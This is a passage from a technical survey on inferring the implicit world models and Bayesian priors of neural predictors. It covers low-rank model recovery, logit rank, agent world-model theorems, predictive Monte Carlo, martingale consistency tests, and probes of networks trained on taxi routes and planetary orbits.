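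For probabilities, the algorithm looks for linearly independent rows instead of distinct ones. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) generalises L* to hidden Markov models and other low-rank sources. After a chosen history, a query returns either the exact probability of a given future or only a random future drawn from the source. With exact probabilities and a two-symbol alphabet, the algorithm can approximate any low-rank source in time that grows polynomially with the rank, the sequence length and the required accuracy. With only random futures, it also needs the source to meet a condition called high fidelity, which some hidden Markov models fail badly.

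Recovering a model from a predictor is much easier than learning it from samples, because the predictor supplies exact probabilities. Suppose a source emits 100 random bits and then a final bit, which is 1 if a secret subset of the 100 contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, except that it is flipped 10% of the time. A hidden Markov model can generate such sequences, but researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from samples alone. With a perfect predictor, 100 queries are enough, one for each position. Each query uses a history with a 1 in that position and 0s elsewhere. The predicted probability that the final bit is 1 is then 0.9 if the position is in the subset and 0.1 if it isn't.

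Liu and Moitra (2024) removed the fidelity condition in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*. Their algorithm works for sources of any fixed rank and needs only random futures. It returns a distribution close to the original in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Its running time and number of queries grow polynomially with the rank, alphabet size, sequence length and required accuracy.

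The algorithm stores a few histories of each length and expresses the forecasts after any other history of that length as a combination of the forecasts after the stored ones. With the two coins, it could store 11 and 00, and the probability of any future after 10 is the average of its probabilities after 11 and 00. The algorithm also stores the coefficients for moving to the next length. For instance, the forecasts after 110 are about 0.81 times those after 111 plus 0.19 times those after 000. To generate a sequence, the algorithm only has to track the coefficients for the current history.

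In practice the coefficients contain errors, and repeated multiplication can make them grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. Liu and Moitra prevent this by replacing the state at every step with the one whose forecasts are closest in KL divergence, among the states that the stored histories allow. This requires solving an optimisation problem for every symbol generated, so the machine is more complicated to run than a plain weighted automaton.

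### The rank of real language models

How useful these results are for language depends on whether real language models have low rank. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) measures the rank of a matrix of logits instead of probabilities. Logits here are the logarithms of the next-token probabilities, shifted so that they average zero over the vocabulary. Each row of the matrix is a history, each column is a future paired with a possible next token, and each entry is the logit of that token after the history followed by the future.

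The experiments covered five models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters: two OLMo models, Llama, Gemma and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from sources such as Wikipedia. To save memory, they usually included only 50 likely tokens for each future. The matrix's singular values, in decreasing order, roughly followed a power law. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the i-th value was roughly proportional to 1/i⁰·⁵³⁶, and smaller parts of the matrix gave a similar exponent.

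When the exponent is above 1/2, a fixed number of dimensions can achieve any given relative error however large the matrix gets, but below 1/2, the number needed for a small error grows in proportion to the matrix's size. An untrained OLMo model had an exponent of about 0.374, so the structure comes from training. The error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply near the start of training and then rose slowly, so the structure appeared early.

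But 0.536 is only just above the threshold. If the power law held indefinitely, halving the relative error would take about 230 million times as many dimensions. The result therefore supports the claim that training creates linear structure more strongly than the claim that a small linear machine could replace a language model.

Golowich and colleagues tested that structure more directly, using relations between histories. They expressed the row for each of 50 target prompts as a combination of the rows for other prompts. They then generated 15-token continuations by running the model only on the other prompts and combining the logits. This worked better than several baselines, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model. It also worked, though less accurately, when the other prompts were scrambled nonsense. Finding the coefficients required running the model on the target prompt followed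 by various futures, so the experiment shows that the relations carry over to new continuations, but not that they can be found without the target prompt.

They also proved that a model has logit rank d exactly when a d-dimensional version of the input-switched affine network (ISAN) can reproduce it. The network's state is a list of d numbers. At each token, the network multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and can also depend on its position in the text. Another matrix turns the state into logits. The network is much like a weighted automaton, except that its linear part produces logits instead of probabilities.

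The two-coin mixture has a Hankel matrix of rank 2, but its logit rank grows without limit as the sequences get longer. The log odds that the next symbol is a one depend only on the number of ones minus the number of zeros so far. They level off at about 1.39 when ones dominate and −1.39 when zeros do, and no finite linear machine can produce a curve that levels off at different values in the two directions. Conversely, if the log odds were proportional to the number of ones minus the number of zeros, the logit rank would be at most 2. Low logit rank therefore indicates simple linear structure, but not necessarily a simple mixture.

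The follow-up paper *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives an algorithm for models whose logit rank is only approximately low. The algorithm chooses a set of histories and futures, builds a provisional machine, and checks it on text generated by the original model. When a future exposes an error, the algorithm adds that future to the set and starts again. For a model of rank d, this can happen only about d times for each position in the text, because each added future must contribute a new direction in a d-dimensional space. The final machine need not be an ISAN, and it solves a linear programme for every token it generates.

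The theorem's guarantee requires the approximation error to fall as a large inverse power of the rank d. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, the measured error fell only as about 1/d⁰·¹, so halving it would take about 1,000 times the rank. The theorem therefore doesn't yet cover the language models that motivated it.

A simplified version produced readable text from TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters. With a rank of 4,000, it generated text about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". An ISAN of that size would need a matrix of 16 million numbers for every token. Each matrix would hold about twice as many numbers as the original network has weights, so the ISAN would be no easier to read than the network.

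### World models from an agent's choices

An agent outputs actions instead of probabilities, so we cannot read its forecasts directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover probabilities from an agent's choices if the agent is good enough at pursuing goals.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. Each action leads to a new state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals made of up to n steps, including goals that offer a choice between two plans. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

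To estimate how likely an action is to lead from state s to state s′, we can give the agent a goal that involves trying the action in s 100 times. The agent must predict in advance whether "at most k" or "more than k" of the tries will reach s′, and it succeeds if its prediction is correct. If the real probability is 0.3, an optimal agent chooses "more than k" for k up to 29 and "at most k" from k = 30 onwards, so we can infer from the switch that the probability is about 0.3.

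For an imperfect agent, the theorem bounds the error in the recovered probability p by

√[2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With p = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Raising n to 10,000 reduces this bound to about 0.007. The bound is much looser relative to the probability when events are rare. For p = 0.001 and n = 100, it is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so a competent agent could be badly wrong about a rare transition.

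Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. An agent needs a world model only for goals with several steps.

The experiments tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the recovered probabilities had a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

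The procedure recovers the real transition probabilities because we assume the agent is competent in the real environment. If we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model. Either way, the observer supplies the list of states, and the result is a table of what each action does, with no prior over hidden causes. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about latent variables when it can't see the full state.

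Nayebi (2026) takes up that question in *What Capable Agents Must Know* and calls the results selection theorems, a term from Wentworth. For fully visible environments, the paper also relaxes the assumptions by letting the agent choose actions at random and requiring it to do well only on average over a set of test goals. With 10,000 tries per goal and an average shortfall of 1% from the best possible success rate, the average error in the transition probabilities is at most about 0.03.

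When the agent sees only part of the state, Nayebi uses bets about future observations. In a simple bet, the agent says whether an event will happen after a given series of actions. The best answer reveals only whether the event's probability is above or below 1/2, and Nayebi constructs environments that have different probabilities but the same best answer to every such bet.

Bets are more informative when the agent can choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the event to a 60% lottery but not to a 70% lottery treats the event's probability as between 60% and 70%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05. If the average shortfall is 1%, the typical error can be as high as 0.15.

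These bets let one query the agent like a predictor. The probabilities of enough future events make up its predictive state. Nayebi proves that if a finite list of these probabilities changes linearly with each action and observation, one can recover the matrices that update the list. The histories used must give sufficiently different predictions, or small errors in the probabilities can cause large errors in the matrices. Nayebi expects the linear assumption to hold in restricted settings where one can reset the environment.

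### From a linear machine to a Bayesian model

Even an exact linear machine may be hard to read as a Bayesian model. In the automaton for the two coins, the state holds a number for each coin. We could instead store the sum and difference of those numbers. The state would then start at (1, 0), change to (0.5, 0.3) after a one, and to (0.34, 0.3) after another. This version gives the same probabilities for every sequence, but its second number isn't the probability of anything. An algorithm that uses only the table cannot distinguish the two versions.

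With the two coins, we can undo this by finding coordinates in which each symbol only rescales the numbers. The scaling factors for a one are then 0.2 and 0.8. But this step relies on our assumption that the source is a mixture of coins, and we can't determine from the machine alone which assumption to make for text.

Like generalised transducers, linear machines can use negative numbers in place of probabilities, so a small linear machine may have no equally small hidden Markov model that matches it. The rank is a lower limit on the number of hidden states, but Kakade and colleagues point out that the number of hidden states can be exponentially larger.

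Closeness in total variation distance, like low log loss, provides almost no evidence of what a predictor does after a very rare trigger. A researcher who suspects a particular trigger can query it directly, but nothing in the algorithms directs queries toward it.

Access to the weights could help with some of these problems, but only the method of Weiss and colleagues uses the network's internal states, which it does to find counterexamples. The other algorithms use only outputs, so they work when the weights are secret but can miss information that the network has learned. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have a good world model but plan badly, in which case examining its activations could reveal parts of that model that its choices don't.

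## Experiments that infer the model from outputs

If a predictor has a prior over coin biases, the fraction of heads in the long sequences it generates will approximately follow that prior. With a flat prior, a few sequences will be almost all heads, a few almost all tails, and the rest spread evenly in between. Researchers can therefore estimate a network's prior by having it generate many long sequences and recording the fraction of heads in each, without first building a weighted automaton.

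### Predictive Monte Carlo

Aswadi and colleagues do this with a method called predictive Monte Carlo, which Fortini and Petrone developed for statistical models. Given a prompt, the network forecasts the next observation. The researchers draw an observation from that forecast, add it to the prompt, and repeat until they have a long continuation. They then compute the latent quantity from the completed sequence, as if it were real data. The values from many continuations serve as samples from the network's implicit posterior after that prompt. Starting with an empty prompt gives samples from its implicit prior.

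The simplest test used a small transformer trained on sequences of 511 coin flips, with each coin's bias θ drawn from a flat prior. The researchers prompted it with 32 flips containing 5 ones, generated 1,000 continuations of 450 flips each, and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. By Bayes' rule, the exact posterior is Beta(6, 28), which has a density proportional to θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷, a mean of 6/34 (about 0.176), and a standard deviation of about 0.064. The 1,000 shares closely followed this distribution. With an empty prompt, the shares closely followed the flat prior.

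The coin-flip program from earlier shows why the method works. After 5 ones in 32 flips, it gives the next flip a 6/34 chance of being a one, or 0.176. If the first simulated flip is a one, the forecast rises to 7/35, or 0.2, and if it is a zero, the forecast falls to 6/35, or 0.171. Continuations with different early flips therefore have different forecasts for the flips that follow. Later flips change the forecast less and less, so each continuation settles on its own share of ones. By de Finetti's theorem, these long-run shares follow the posterior when the sequence is exchangeable.

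A program that always output 6/34 would give the same forecast for the next flip, but its continuations would all approach the same share of ones. After 450 flips, the standard deviation of that share across continuations would be 0.017, compared with 0.062 for the coin-flip program.

Comparing two predictors only on their next forecasts can be misleading, because a narrow posterior and a wide one can have the same average. Several earlier studies compared networks with candidate Bayesian models this way, and some regression studies compared only the networks' best guesses, which give even less information.

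### Memorised tasks and the general prior

Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of source:

| Source | Latent quantity | How they compute it from a continuation | Observations per training sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn with balls of 12 colours | Share of each colour | Frequency of each colour | 255 |
| Linear regression with 8 inputs | 8 coefficients | Least-squares fit | 64 |
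| Markov chain with 10 states | 100 transition probabilities | Frequency of each transition | 1,024 |

In the regression case, the researchers drew the inputs at random and used the network to generate only the outputs. The network in earlier regression studies gave a single best guess, so they had to change it to give probabilities for 256 ranges of values.

For each kind of source, they drew M tasks from a general prior. Each task is one set of urn proportions, coefficients or transition probabilities. They then trained a network on fresh sequences from only those M tasks and compared it with two ideal Bayesians. The memorising Bayesian gives each training task a prior probability of 1/M and every other task zero. The generalising Bayesian uses the general prior. The memorising Bayesian has the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution, because its prior generated the training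 sequences.

With few training tasks, the networks learned the memorising prior. At M = 8 for urns and regression and M = 4 for Markov chains, samples from an empty prompt matched the set of training tasks, and samples after a prompt from one of those tasks matched the memorising posterior. The match was looser for Markov chains, perhaps because a network with about 100,000 weights had to track 90 independent probabilities.

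With many tasks, the networks' posteriors moved towards the generalising one. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) discovered this shift for regression, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning*, by comparing networks' best guesses with those of the two Bayesians. They called the point where it happens the task-diversity threshold. Aswadi and colleagues found the same shift in the posterior for all three kinds of source. It was harder to see in the prior, because a large set of tasks drawn from the general prior looks much like that prior.

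Limited capacity may explain the shift. Memorising 65,536 regression tasks, the largest number in the experiments, means storing about 524,000 coefficients, whereas the general rule needs none of them. Whatever the cause, a network above the threshold acts as if tasks it never saw in training were possible, so someone who knows the training prior completely can still be wrong about the network's implicit prior.

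The implicit prior can also change during training. At intermediate diversity, the networks first approached the generalising posterior and later moved towards the memorising one. Carroll and colleagues had reported this pattern, called transient generalisation, for regression in 2025. Aswadi and colleagues saw it in the posteriors at M = 32 for urns and regression, and at M = 8 for Markov chains. A prior recovered from such a network halfway through training would therefore differ from one recovered at the end.

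One result for urns suggests a network may not have a single prior. The shift towards the generalising posterior appeared in the samples from long continuations, but not in the network's forecasts during the first 16 draws. The researchers explain that the network behaves more like the memorising Bayesian early in a sequence. A real Bayesian uses the same prior at every position. If the network's early forecasts fit one prior and its later forecasts fit another, the samples from its continuations combine both priors.

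### A posterior that matched neither reference

The clearest failure was in regression. The researchers trained the network on eight tasks (M = 8), then gave it eight examples from a new task. The memorising Bayesian would put its probability on the training task that fitted best, while the generalising Bayesian would move towards the true coefficients. Samples from the network's continuations matched neither posterior.

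Aswadi and colleagues give two possible explanations and cannot tell which is right. The network may have a third posterior that differs from both references, or its forecasts may be too inconsistent with one another for the samples to represent any posterior. A match between the samples and a known Bayesian model is evidence that the method has worked. Without such a match, researchers need a separate test of whether the network's forecasts are consistent.

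### Whether a network's forecasts fit together

The martingale property provides such a test. For exchangeable data, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one, averaged over everything that could happen in between. After one head, for example, the coin-flip program gives the next flip a 2/3 probability of heads. It gives the flip after that a 3/4 probability of heads if the next flip is heads and 1/2 if it is tails. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The program that follows the gambler's fallacy fails this test because, after one head, it gives heads a probability of 1/3 on the next flip but an average of 5/12 on the one after that.

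*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a drug trial to show why the martingale property matters in practice. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the rest, so that it can decide whether to stop the trial early. If the martingale property fails, the model's average prediction for patient 51 can depend on whether it fills in that patient first or last. When patient 51 comes last, the only added data are the model's own guesses for the other patients, so the paper calls the change an "introspective hallucination".

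The experiments tested six models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT up to GPT-4, all of which are now several generations old. Each model read a series of observations and generated continuations. The experiments checked whether the average stayed constant along the continuations and whether successive observations were correlated as a Bayesian model would require. They compared the results with the range that a Bayesian model with a vague prior would produce. The choice of prior hardly mattered, because 50 or more observations outweigh any reasonable prior.

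- **Coin flips.** After 50 flips, most models passed on continuations of 25 flips, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three biases. Failures were more common on continuations of 100 flips.
- **Numbers from a bell curve.** After 100 numbers with an average of −1, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on continuations of 50 numbers.
- **Medical records in words.** Each record said whether a patient had a symptom and a disease. After 80 records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on continuations of 40.

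Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as the prompt included more coin flips. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian model's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt contained only a few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B were closer to the Bayesian rate, and these two had also done best on the martingale tests with coins.

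They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence for this because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. But the researchers designed their tests to tolerate some errors of this kind, and the failures with numbers and medical records came on fairly short continuations.

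The tests also rule out only Bayesians who treat the data as exchangeable. Suppose an observer thinks that a string of digits is equally likely to come from a fair coin or to alternate between 0 and 1. After seeing a 0, the observer gives a probability of 3/4 that the next digit is 1 and 1/4 that the digit after that is 1. This observer follows Bayes' rule but fails the martingale test. Strings of digits on the internet often follow patterns, so a language model could fail for the same reason. The failure would still be a problem for the drug company, which knows that the order of its patients is irrelevant.

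Instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests instead of just predicting text, may also be a factor. Falck and colleagues suggest that it may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse with coins than the largest GPT-3 model.

### How much the inconsistency costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail such tests, but argue that we should measure how much the failures increase log loss. Suppose a Bayesian's forecast is 0.5, while a model forecasts 0.6 after reading some examples in one order and 0.4 after reading them in another. The model's two forecasts average to the Bayesian's, but using either one alone raises the expected loss by about 0.029 bits. Chlon and colleagues prove that a model's average extra loss equals the extra loss of its order-averaged forecast plus the additional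 loss from using just one order, which is never negative.

They then measured the total extra loss for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, after mixing 1% uniform guessing into the models' predictions to avoid extreme losses. After 256 coin flips, loss on the next flip was higher than the Bayesian reference's by 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. With four symbols instead of two, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

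These losses are small for most practical purposes but too large to identify a prior. After 64 heads in 256 flips, the coin-flip program gives heads a probability of 0.252, while the raw frequency is 0.250. The KL divergence between these forecasts is about 0.00001 bits, less than a thousandth of the smaller model's extra loss. A network could therefore use any reasonable prior, or no prior, and still be as close to the Bayesian forecast as these models are.

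Short prompts are more informative because the prior matters more in them. Chlon and colleagues found that on short prompts the models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian reference than to the raw frequencies. But raw frequencies are a weak baseline because they give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. Another of the paper's "non-Bayesian" baselines adds one to each count before computing frequencies. For coins, this is the same rule that the coin-flip program uses, and it is Bayesian with a flat prior.

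The reply therefore addresses a different question from the one Falck and colleagues asked. It shows that a model can predict almost as well as a Bayesian even if its forecasts aren't fully consistent. But predictive Monte Carlo feeds a network's forecasts back into it hundreds of times, so small inconsistencies can build up even if each one barely reduces accuracy.

### Tests on networks built to be Bayesian

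Language models learn from all kinds of text, so their inconsistency may not be surprising. A fairer test uses networks trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions. TabPFN, for example, is a transformer trained on large numbers of artificial data tables. Given a new table with some outcomes missing, it predicts the missing values in a single pass.

Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) prove in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* that such networks can, in principle, do this well for a standard kind of regression in which the correct forecast is a bell curve. They construct a transformer in which each attention layer carries out one step of a calculation that converges on the curve's mean and variance. The final part of the network turns these into probabilities for ranges of values. The error in the mean and variance shrinks exponentially with the number of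 layers.

They also show that accuracy on sequences longer than those in training depends on how the network scales its attention, and that very long sequences are intrinsically harder. Both findings matter for predictive Monte Carlo, which needs long continuations. Aswadi and colleagues kept every completed sequence within the length used in training, so each regression estimate came from only 64 examples.

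Nagler and Rügamer found in 2025 that TabPFN nevertheless fails the martingale test. Statisticians have since looked for weaker conditions under which continuations still give meaningful samples. One allows forecasts to drift on average if the expected drift shrinks towards zero. According to Aswadi and colleagues, Ng and colleagues found that TabPFN does not meet this condition either, although the uncertainty ranges they computed from its continuations contained the true value about as often as they should. Another condition requires the total expected drift to be finite. Fortini and colleagues tried to check this for TabPFN in 2026, but needed so many simulations that the results were inconclusive. A small transformer trained on coin flips passed their checks for an even weaker version, but the results for TabPFN were again inconclusive.

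Even if a network met these weaker conditions, the samples might not come from its prior. For example, the program that follows the gambler's fallacy has a finite total expected drift, and each of its long continuations settles at half heads and half tails. Predictive Monte Carlo would therefore produce a prior concentrated on a fair coin. But a Bayesian with that prior would always forecast 1/2, while the program gives heads a probability of 1/3 after one head. The weaker conditions ensure that continuations settle, but not that each forecast is an average of the values at which they might settle.

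Researchers could catch this error by comparing the forecasts that the recovered prior implies with the network's forecasts on short prompts. Agreement would be evidence that the recovered prior is the network's implicit prior, while disagreement would show that it isn't, even if its cause were unknown.

*Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related test to language models that reason in words. It records the probability a model gives to a claim before and after the model reasons at length or sees outside evidence. It then uses linear regression to check whether the first probability predicts the direction of the change. A positive slope means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which the paper calls belief entrenchment.

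A Bayesian should not be able to predict the direction of its own next change in belief, but a better-informed observer may be able to if the Bayesian's prior does not match the world. For example, if someone expects fair coins but keeps receiving biased ones, an observer who knows the bias could predict which way their beliefs will move. So when the evidence comes from outside the model, a nonzero score could reflect either faulty updating or a mistaken prior. Falck and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by testing models on data they generate themselves.

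### Eliciting priors from language models

Psychologists can also find a person's prior by iterated learning. The person sees some data and estimates the quantity behind it. The experimenter generates new data from that estimate and shows it to the next person, or to the same person in a later round. If everyone updates by Bayes' rule and samples an estimate from their posterior, the estimates eventually follow the prior, whatever the starting point.

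For example, suppose a person believes that a coin lands heads either 1/4 or 3/4 of the time, with prior probabilities of 80% and 20%. We start with the 3/4 coin, show the person one flip, and ask which coin it is. The probability that they choose the 1/4 coin is 66%. If we then flip the coin they chose and ask again, the probability rises to 78%. After a third round it is 80%, which matches the prior even though we started with the less likely coin.

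*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) applied this method to GPT-4, running 100 chains of prompts in each experiment. The tasks included estimating proportions, the strength of causes and everyday quantities. The network's weights stayed fixed, and only the data in the prompt changed from round to round.

The approach assumes that the model updates by Bayes' rule, which the martingale tests call into question. It also requires the model to sample from its posterior. If the person in the coin example always named the more probable coin, they would choose the 1/4 coin after either result, because its posterior probability is 57% after heads and 92% after tails. The chain would then suggest a prior of 100% for that coin. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines the task of estimating proportions and proposes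 a way to tell whether a model is sampling or choosing deterministically.

In separate work, Zhu and Griffiths asked language models directly for probabilities and found that the answers often break the rules of probability, in ways that resemble human errors. For example, P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A and B) + P(A or B) for any two events A and B. If a model's answers violate this rule, no prior can reproduce them all. The model's token probabilities still define a proper distribution over text, so the inconsistency is in what the model writes about events. Its forecasts of text may have a different implicit model.

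*AutoElicit* (2024) similarly tests whether the prior that a language model states for a prediction problem is the one it uses when it learns from examples in a prompt. To find the prior in use, the researchers tell the model what kind of formula to apply, such as a linear one, collect its predictions, and find the coefficients that best fit them. If the model isn't using that kind of formula, the fit will be poor, which at least provides a warning.

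### Maps of city streets

Researchers often know the rules of a predictor's source but have no particular prior in mind. They can still test whether the predictor's forecasts are consistent with those rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with directions for taxi rides in Manhattan.

Three transformers were trained on routes through a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or east. The first transformer learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. The second learned from 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the streets' lengths, as if traffic varied. The third learned from 91 million random walks.

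By the usual measures, all three networks had learned the map. The turn to which they assigned the highest probability was almost always legal. A linear function of their internal activations identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The first network produced the shortest possible route in 97% of cases.

Legal moves are weak evidence that a predictor tracks the state of the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, and the only illegal move is to drop one into a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

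They therefore tested longer continuations, counting a continuation as allowed if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two routes that differ in intersection or destination and checks whether the network correctly identifies the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Both tests compare the network with the true map's states, much as one would compare two histories to see whether they share a predictive state.

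| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect score is 1. The researchers also drew the map implied by the third network's directions for 6,400 trips. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they introduced errors into correct directions at the same rate that the network made them. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to the real one.

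Detours also made the first network much less reliable. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. But the network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced.

They found similar gaps between performance and consistency in language models. GPT-4 solved all their logic puzzles about three people in three seats when the clues fully determined the answer. But its compression precision was only 0.21, meaning that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often allowed different further clues after each set.

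The scores depend partly on the 1% cutoff, because a small change in one probability can turn a forbidden continuation into an allowed one. Vafa and colleagues tried other cutoffs and rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends their approach with a check that uses adversarial sequences and needs no cutoff.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned Newton's laws. The network was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for).

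In their test, called an inductive bias probe, they train copies of the network further on 100 small artificial data sets of 100 examples each and see how each copy fills in the missing values. If the network has learned Newton's model, each copy should give the same answer for situations with the same masses, relative positions and velocities, and similar answers for similar situations. Instead, the copies often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

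They also trained the network to predict gravitational force, and then used software to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one sample, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so the force did not depend on distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple model that had access to the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law every time.

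A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so no predictor could infer the mass from such an orbit. The force depends on that mass, so the test was arguably unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network two correct force values from each test orbit. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits depend on both masses. The best formula for this network's answers, proportional to m₁/eʳ where r is the distance between the bodies, was still wrong.

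However, the probe measures what a network learns from further training, which changes its weights. It therefore tests how useful the network's knowledge is for new tasks and gives only indirect evidence about the model behind its original forecasts.

### Whose model the tests look for

The studies of taxi routes and orbits both start with a model that the experimenters chose. A low score shows that the network did not learn that model, but it may have learned another that fits its training data just as well.

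For example, suppose that in the taxi data with varied street lengths, two drivers reach the same corner on the way to the same destination, and one has detoured to avoid Broadway. The detour suggests that Broadway is slow on that trip, so a good Bayesian would forecast different turns for the two drivers, and the compression test would count this as an error. Similarly, an ideal predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to legal but wasteful turns, which would lower its distinction recall. The network trained on random walks largely avoids these problems, so its compression score of 0.50 is stronger evidence of a real inconsistency.

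A low log loss on shortest routes barely constrains forecasts after detours, which makes the failures on detours less surprising. The test shows that the network's behaviour on shortest routes does not extend to detours, which matters to anyone who wants to use the network as a map.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that, for orbits, a network can learn a different correct model. Newton's laws predict a planet's next position from its recent motion and the force on it. Kepler had earlier described the orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, so one can also fit an ellipse to all the past positions and continue along it. For a single planet, both methods give the same orbit.

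Liu and colleagues first found that the network from the earlier study had only a rough internal map of space. That network divided each coordinate into 7,000 ranges and had to learn separately what each one meant. They then trained new networks that took coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up.

These networks learned different things depending on how many past positions they received. With 100 past positions, a linear map from the network's activations recovered the ellipse's dimensions almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force less well, with an R² of about 0.9. With only two, the map recovered the force better than the ellipse's dimensions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. The network given 100 positions also predicted better. In these simulations, every planet orbited the same sun, so the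 force depended only on position, which made it easier to recover than in the earlier study.

Someone who had tested the network with the longer view only for Newton's forces might have concluded that it had no coherent model. The result shows that a network can fail a test for one model and still have learned another. It doesn't show that the original network had learned Kepler's model, because that network had only a rough map of space and was trained differently.

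Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe requires the experimenter to specify a model, which they call a limitation for anyone trying to find the model a network actually uses. They began looking for alternative models in networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they trained such a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. They then tested whether the networks group together boards with the same legal moves, and found a significant tendency to do so in every network they tried. This describes part of what the networks had learned, but the researchers still had to think of the hypothesis first.

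Predictive Monte Carlo requires less guesswork because researchers don't have to propose a prior, but they must still decide what to compute from each continuation. For coin flips, the share of ones is an obvious choice, and for regression they can fit the coefficients. For ordinary text, nobody knows which quantities to compute, and Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method carries over directly to large language models.

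## Experiments that look inside networks trained on a known source

Researchers who generate a network's training data can calculate what an ideal Bayesian would believe after every sequence. They can look for those beliefs in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it reads. Most of these experiments use hidden Markov models, for which the ideal beliefs are easy to calculate but depend on more than how many times each symbol has appeared.

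### Belief updating with two hidden states

Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B. It emits a one with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B. After each symbol, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer who knows these rules, and who starts out thinking that the two states are equally likely, updates as follows:

1. The first symbol is a one, so the probability of A rises to (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80.
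2. The source may now switch, so the probability that it is in A for the next symbol is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74.
3. The second symbol is also a one, so the probability of A rises to (0.74 × 0.8)/(0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2), or about 0.92.

Just before the second symbol, the observer forecasts a one with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 0.64. Recent symbols count for more than old ones because the state may have changed since the old ones appeared. The probability of A is 0.42 after a one followed by a zero and 0.58 after a zero followed by a one, whereas the coin-flip program would treat those two histories as the same.

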